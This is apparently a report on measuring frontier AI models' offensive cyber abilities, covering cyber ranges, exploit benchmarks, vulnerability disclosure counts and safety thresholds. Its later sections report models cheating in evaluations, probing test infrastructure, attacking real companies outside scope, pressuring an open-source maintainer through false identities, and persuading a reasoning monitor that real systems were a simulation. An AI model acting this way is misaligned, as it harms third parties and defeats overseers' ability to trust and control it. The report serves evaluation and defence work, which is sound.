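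Newer models also gain more from large budgets on The Last Ones. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the curves for the newest models rose steeply after the first million tokens. A test that stopped at a million tokens would have missed most of the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues argue that testers should publish the whole curve, because it shows what both well-funded attackers and people with little money could do.

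### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. Mythos Preview stood out because it sometimes got through the long final steps.

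This version of Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so most of the industrial part went untested.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI published new results for both models. It had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 now completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI concluded that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release. Tests of an earlier version may therefore be out of date.

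Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83% at 95% confidence, and three in ten with a rate of about 11% to 60%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The two intervals overlap from about 31% to 60%.

Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is safer. In twenty attempts between them at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. If the models were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

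The counts of completed attacks are again six and three, so they also don't establish that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than the older one. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because the older checkpoint never completed it. With only ten attempts, the average number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of completed attacks, because it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5.

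The exact success rate matters less when an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 60% chance per attempt, that rises to 99%. These odds apply only where failed attempts have no consequences, as on AISI's first two ranges, where agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

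*AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab with an open set of ranges, also found that frontier systems could make progress through simulated company networks. They could complete "a non-trivial fraction" of the realistic attack tasks and get past some of the defences on individual machines. This is a more modest claim than a complete takeover, but it makes it less likely that AISI's results were peculiar to its two ranges.

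### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built a series of harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and software on individual machines that detects and blocks suspicious activity.

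The biggest change from the earlier ranges was that Zero Energy had no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models can discover and exploit a way through a network whose designers have not deliberately left one. In The Last Ones, an agent that kept looking would eventually find something useful because AISI had put it there, whereas in Zero Energy it might find nothing.

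The agents started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials or internet access. AISI instructed them only to take administrative control of the research area. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
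| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin (2026) reported that run under the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9 objects in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this compares passing a test with building one, and has no bearing on how long human attackers would take.

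The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, which isn't unusually many by AISI's standards, since AISI had allowed 100 million for each attempt at The Last Ones. AISI can't precisely measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result doesn't give a rate of progress. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only seven months after an AI model first completed a small, weakly defended range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

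### How much twelve out of twelve establishes

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, so it may still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% success rate would solve twelve runs in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05, and a model with a lower rate would do so less often. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs gives a bound of about 76%, so the two models may be equally reliable on this range. The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better is its speed and cost, since it needed a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money that GPT-6 Astra did.

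GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve the range, and three failed attempts would have been enough to show that it was worse than GPT-6.2 Astra under the same conditions. If the two models were equally good and three of fifteen attempts failed, the chance that those three would be GPT-5.6 Sol's only three attempts is 1 in 455. However, AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

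The models' scores on isolated tasks did little to predict so sharp a difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% on short network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra had 100%. Compounding could explain part of the difference, since a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time has about a 14% chance of completing 32 steps without retries. But the short tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, and the gap was larger on tasks that required finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% on those, while GPT-6 Astra again scored 100%. That skill probably matters more in a network with no deliberately planted attack route.

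AISI's account of what the two Astra models did supports this reading. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy.

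The bounds of 76% and 78% come from runs on a single network, so they show that the Astra models can solve Zero Energy repeatedly, but not what share of comparable company networks the models could take over. Any mistake in the design of Zero Energy would have been present in all 23 completed Astra runs.

### An accidental head start

An error in Zero Energy's network configuration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether models can gain initial access. The earlier ranges don't test this either, because their agents also started inside the network.

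The error weakens the claim that the models broke into a well-secured company, and it is unclear how the models would have done without it. It doesn't make the test unrealistic, because ordinary companies, with less time and more machines, make such mistakes too. Specialists had spent five months on this network and reviewed its design, and they still left an unintended opening. AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

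No security team or AI watched the network for intruders or responded to alerts, although protective software ran automatically. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice something. Evading detection was also the ability that improved least in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52% on tasks that involved it, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

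The network was also easier to attack than a fully protected one. AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. An agent succeeded once it gained control of the research area, so it didn't have to steal files unnoticed or keep its access for weeks.

The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. An attacker therefore had fewer places to search, which made the task easier, but also fewer weak points to find, which made it harder. AISI acknowledges that most companies now rely on cloud services to manage their accounts, so a network that runs entirely on its own premises is unusual.

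Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but recorded no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". This need not contradict the result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning in such reports. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but it still had missing updates, disabled protections and a configuration error. A model could defeat Zero Energy and still fail against a target without those gaps.

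AISI also tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched that version with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity work and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access, according to Thesis9.

Other features of the test may have held the models back. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve it. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters for real intrusions because criminals have no reason to make the agent work without help.

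Before those measurements were available, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, described the progress of frontier models as changing the risks facing all organisations. The NCSC had helped to review Zero Energy, so its statement is a response to AISI's finding and doesn't independently confirm it. That would take other testers and other networks. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models on it next.

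## Can AI find and exploit flaws that nobody knew about?

The gaps that the agents used in Zero Energy were specific to one network. A flaw in a widely used program, by contrast, exists on every machine that runs it. If the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that nobody who could fix it knows about it, even a company that installs every update on the day it comes out is exposed.

### From a flaw to an attack

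Suppose the program the kitchen company uses to read suppliers' invoices contains a mistake. Finding the mistake is vulnerability discovery. Somebody then has to write an exploit, which uses the mistake to do something the program should never allow, such as running an attacker's own code. To carry out an attack, the criminals also have to get the exploit to a machine that runs the flawed version, and the access they gain has to be worth having.

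Many flaws never lead to a working exploit. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes the firm's test on real systems, notes that flawed code may never run in a product's actual setup, or that attackers may be unable to reach it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's own searches. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

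### Tests built on known flaws

Exploitation is easier to test than discovery, because testers can use flaws that are already public. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program scores the model's progress on a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choosing.

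The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could usually reach the faulty code and often crashed the engine, but none got to the top of the ladder in the main comparison. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Counting crashes as successes would have hidden most of this difference.

*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, with 898 known flaws in three kinds of software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the tasks, with two hours for each and some protections switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so 157 is about 25 to 29% of the achievable total. In another 69 tasks, Mythos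 Preview succeeded through a flaw other than the one it was given.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about the old flaws used in the benchmark during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI also allowed five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any attempt ran code, so a perfect score does not mean the model succeeds every time.

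Even without that problem, a test on known flaws gives a model two large advantages. The patch shows where the mistake is, and the testers have chosen flaws that they know or strongly suspect an attacker can exploit. Somebody looking for a zero-day has neither advantage. Exploiting known flaws is therefore a different ability from discovering new ones, though it still matters to defenders because companies can take weeks to install a patch, and attackers can use the flaw until they do.

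OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data, so the model couldn't have remembered them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them as part of an exploit. This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in a heavily protected program. It gives little indication of how often Astra can do so, because OpenAI had not set the test up to count discoveries.

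### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues switched from benchmarks to zero-days because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has written about. They gave copies of Mythos Preview the source code of real programs and a short request to look for flaws, then left them to work. In April 2026 the researchers reported zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser.

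The oldest flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an outsider crash a machine. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the oldest flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

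The improvement in exploitation was larger. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people without such training might be able to do this work in future.

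### Was it overhyped?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about exploitation and discovery. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

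Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovering flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But in those months Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and open-source developers to search their own software with Mythos Preview, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. The extra searching would raise the number of disclosed flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

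A fairer comparison gives an old and a new model the same number of tries, as Anthropic had done with about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 of the less serious kinds of crash, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 didn't take full control of any. The runs may not have cost the same, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but the results fit Epoch AI's view that the jump was mainly in exploitation.

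Results from curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. However, the developers had presumably already fixed the easier flaws those tools found, so the remaining ones were unusually hard to find.

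Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) goes further and calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence doesn't support such a flat denial. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is probably that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found people still had to direct the models and check their results.

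### How many of the flaws are real, and how serious?

"Thousands of vulnerabilities" can refer to suspected flaws or confirmed ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first large set of figures for open-source software in May, and the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the disclosure counts from the same day. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) has since extended the count to November and to the company's other models.

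| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is anything the model flagged, before anyone checked it. By November, six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the firms look first at the findings that seem most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check.

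The model is less reliable at rating how severe a flaw is. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but the ratings come from Anthropic's records.

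The maintainers' view deserves more weight, since they know whether normal use of the program ever reaches the faulty code. Their figure also casts doubt on the claim that Mythos Preview ranks flaws well, because a model that marks nine in ten findings as urgent gives a busy volunteer little help in choosing what to fix. Still, the maintainers themselves considered about half of the findings in Garrity's comparison serious.

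The patch count is the most reliable number in the table because each patch reflects a maintainer's own judgment, separate from Anthropic's, that the flaw is worth fixing. Only 12% of reported flaws had a patch by November. Some of the others may not be worth fixing, but patches also take time to write, and Anthropic said in May that several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. The count also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

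### Claims that nobody can check yet

When Anthropic announced its April findings, more than 99% of the flaws had no patch. Anthropic couldn't describe those flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders had to take most of the claims on trust, which Schneier on Security calls "a big problem".

People who find flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainers privately and publishing the details later, normally 90 days after the discovery or about 45 days after a patch. To show that it isn't inventing or rewriting findings in the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. A match shows that Anthropic had written that exact report before it published the hash, but not that the report was right. Confirming that requires people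 to examine the flaw itself.

The records have contained errors. Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when the detailed ledger listed 202. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated one another. These errors make the exact totals doubtful, but public advisories for flaws in well-known programs show that at least some of the listed flaws are real.

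### FrontierCyber

The number of flaws found is a poor way to compare models, because it depends on where people looked and how much they spent. Irregular designed the FrontierCyber test to use real software and hold everything else constant. A task might give the model a current phone, router or database and tell it to read a protected file. Irregular plants no flaw and gives no hint about how to reach the file. The model proves it succeeded by recovering hidden text. Because flaws become public and software changes, Irregular compares models only on the same frozen version of the test, at about the same time.

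Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 of these tasks, which it had sorted by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven tasks) | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are rough. Irregular has no known solution to measure against, so it has to estimate difficulty from things like how closely experts have already examined the code. The failure on the elite tasks is also not conclusive, because a model able to solve a quarter of such tasks would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

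Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws (zero-days), including in a widely used database and a mobile phone. Not all of the 86 successes on FrontierCyber involved zero-days, because some tasks use older software with known flaws. Astra also broke into a browser's engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which confines a web page's code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular estimated that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

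### The "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. A model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems and without human help.
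- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level below "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first model to reach that threshold, and it released the model two days later.

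The main evidence for the first condition comes from long tests against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's sandbox within 29 hours, but the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. In a separate internal test of 22 pieces of software, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

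Whether this amounts to "many" well-protected systems is a matter of judgement. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which suggests it does not, but OpenAI's own tests included a browser with its normal protections, and Irregular may have given the model less computing effort. Irregular's CyScenarioBench results support the second condition, with Astra completing complex attack scenarios in 59% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. But OpenAI's summary of its decision follows the wording of the first condition, so the rating seems to be based mainly on zero-days.

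OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the most important tests and judged the result. A company that does this has a reason to rate its models too low, since a "Critical" rating delays a release and limits what customers can do. It may also gain from making a product sound formidable, and Schneier on Security called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Outside work reduces this conflict of interest. Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts of Anthropic's runs on ExploitBench, Irregular ran its own tests of Astra, and AISI's later result on Zero Energy agreed with OpenAI's rating. All of them still needed the developers' cooperation to access the models.

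Anthropic said it was keeping Mythos Preview from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It cited no threshold like OpenAI's. It gave access to about 50 partners instead and said that a general release would have to wait for better safeguards. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed judging models by how much they reduce the cost of an attack. Their method does not set a point at which to hold a model back, but it would detect a danger that OpenAI's two conditions miss, that of a model that fails against well-protected targets but makes ordinary attacks on companies like the kitchen maker much cheaper.

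### A restricted release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public without its most advanced cyber abilities, which went first to a small group of testers. Organisations and individuals who do defensive work can apply for wider access through the Daybreak Blue programme, which checks who they are. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more requests, and automated monitors can block answers or stop an agent mid-task.

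The restrictions greatly limit what ordinary customers can get the model to do. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, while the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. OpenAI's results on the newer V8 test also come from the model with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary user could get from it. The restrictions also hinder defenders without special access, and OpenAI expected the checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

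It is harder to measure how well the limits hold against a determined attacker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up the model's own refusals. Four outside firms found no way around the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, did find new ones before the release, and the company added protections against them.

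## Do test results carry over to real networks?

Tests differ from attacks on real companies in several ways, some of which make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, while others hide part of its ability. For example, most customers cannot use GPT-6 Astra at the strength that OpenAI tested.

| Feature of many tests | Resulting estimate of real-world ability | Has anyone measured the effect? |
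|---|---|---|
| No defenders responding | Too high | Not on AISI's ranges |
| No penalty for setting off alarms | Too high | Partly, in one cloud system |
| A starting position inside the network | Too high for a whole attack | No |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary customers | Yes |
| A capped token budget | Too low | Yes |
| A simple scaffold | Too low | Partly, mostly outside hacking |
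| No human partner | Too low | Barely |

### Alarms that nobody answers

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. But nobody responded to alerts in Zero Energy, so AISI has not yet published a result against a live security team.

The risk of detection builds up over a long attack, like the risk of error. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, even a model that never made a mistake would finish only about half of its 32-step attacks. An agent also can't easily retry once defenders lock it out.

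Real defenders can be slow to respond. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defence is harder to automate than attack. An attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked, but a defensive action often has no clear sign of success. Defensive actions also take place on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action while the attacking agent keeps working.

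Whether the other two advantages apply in practice depends on the attacker. Starting inside the network is realistic for criminals with a stolen password. Results without safeguards overstate what an ordinary customer could do, as OpenAI's comparison of restricted and unrestricted access showed, but they are a fair guide to what an attacker could do with an equally capable open-weight model.

The token cap is the best measured of the test features that hide a model's ability. Raising it more than tripled one model's time horizon in the Lyptus study. Nobody can add up the effects in the table to get a corrected score, because the effect of live defenders is still unknown and may be the largest.

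### When a model breaks the rules

Models can also reach the goal of a test in ways the testers did not allow. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to do this in cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI counts an action as cheating if it offers a shortcut to the goal and is either outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI does not assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive.

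AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models tried to cheat in 8 to 14% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs.

Based on these figures, cheating could have added at most about 14 percentage points to GPT-5.4's success rate, even if every attempt had worked and gone unnoticed. The real limit is somewhat higher because AISI's method misses some attempts. AISI also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so cheating is unlikely to explain why newer models score so much better, unless they have also become much better at cheating without being caught.

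Even when testers catch a model cheating, the run is hard to score. If they count it as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have found a permitted solution with the same number of tokens. If they discard such runs, they probably lose more hard tasks than easy ones, since AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

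Cheating can take considerable skill. In one AISI test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, the model tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure design.

AISI has another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, to look for cheating. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. Staff also read transcripts from every capability evaluation that AISI publishes. They know of no successful cheating in the published results, though some could have gone unnoticed.

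Asking the model is less reliable. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

### AISI attacks its own cloud

Tests on real systems avoid some of the problems of simulated ones. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise against a staging version of its research platform, a separate copy for testing changes. The copy had no real users or data, but it had the same defences and detection systems as the working platform. It ran in the cloud, unlike Zero Energy, and AISI had built it for research rather than as a target.

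The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Several models found and exploited serious flaws that AISI had not known about. One found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

AISI compared an agent working alone with a security researcher who guided a model and approved each action. Both found the unexpected weakness, so a human partner was not essential here. But this is one comparison on one system, and a person might matter more where the agent gets stuck. A third approach, in which a model only read the source code, produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of those flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting through the reports took more of the engineers' time than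 handling the results of either other approach.

A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on credentials. AISI does not report whether these alerts would have come early enough to stop the agent.

### Searching government code

The British government has also tried the models on its own software, this time purely for defence. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public organisations searched published government code. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, about £32 each excluding staff time. Some were already known or were covered by other protections. Others were critical, including one that would have let an outsider run code in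 a system supporting an important digital service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The trial suggests that tests with a simple scaffold may understate what models can do. Teams got the best results when they gave models narrow jobs within a larger process. One team used a chain of six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's work, and a person then checked the findings. With a good process, many models just behind the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones. A test that gives every model the same simple scaffold may therefore also exaggerate the differences between them.

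The Government Cyber Coordination Centre cautions that a model with a high benchmark score may not be able to find and fix real flaws. Its own trial supports a fairly narrow claim about real-world ability, because the models searched code and did not have to move through a live network.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real outside systems after the tests' isolation failed or testers had allowed internet access. Nobody intended these cases as experiments, but they show what models can do to targets that no tester designed.

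Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 got malicious code to run on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
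- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The seven runs in the four cases each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

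Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly posted credentials in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted those affected.

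Meta said that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that a model had exploited a real website that it wrongly treated as part of an exercise (quoted in Willison, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, 2026).

All of these tests came from Irregular, and they are not independent evidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same issue as Anthropic's and says that models from several developers attacked the same real domain. That target lacked common security practices and was easy for most frontier models to exploit. Irregular therefore thinks the incident shows little that is notable about any one model's ability. The firm has an interest in making the incident look minor, but the developers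 also describe mostly simple methods. Martin likewise reports that models got in through basic means in most of the summer's cases.

Irregular's figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations measures how rarely models strayed outside the simulation. Nobody knows how often they succeed against real companies, because the disclosures concentrate on attacks that worked. A model that scans 9,000 targets and enters one has not shown that it could enter a particular company, but many criminals don't care which company they rob and can look for the weakest target.

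These cases also suggest that undefended ranges, where nobody responds to the attack, may be a reasonable approximation of some companies' networks. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of its 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the actions from succeeding.

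All these models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's insistence that everything was a simulation. Anthropic also largely accepted that explanation at first, but now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, despite considerable evidence that its surroundings were real.

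### The Hugging Face intrusion

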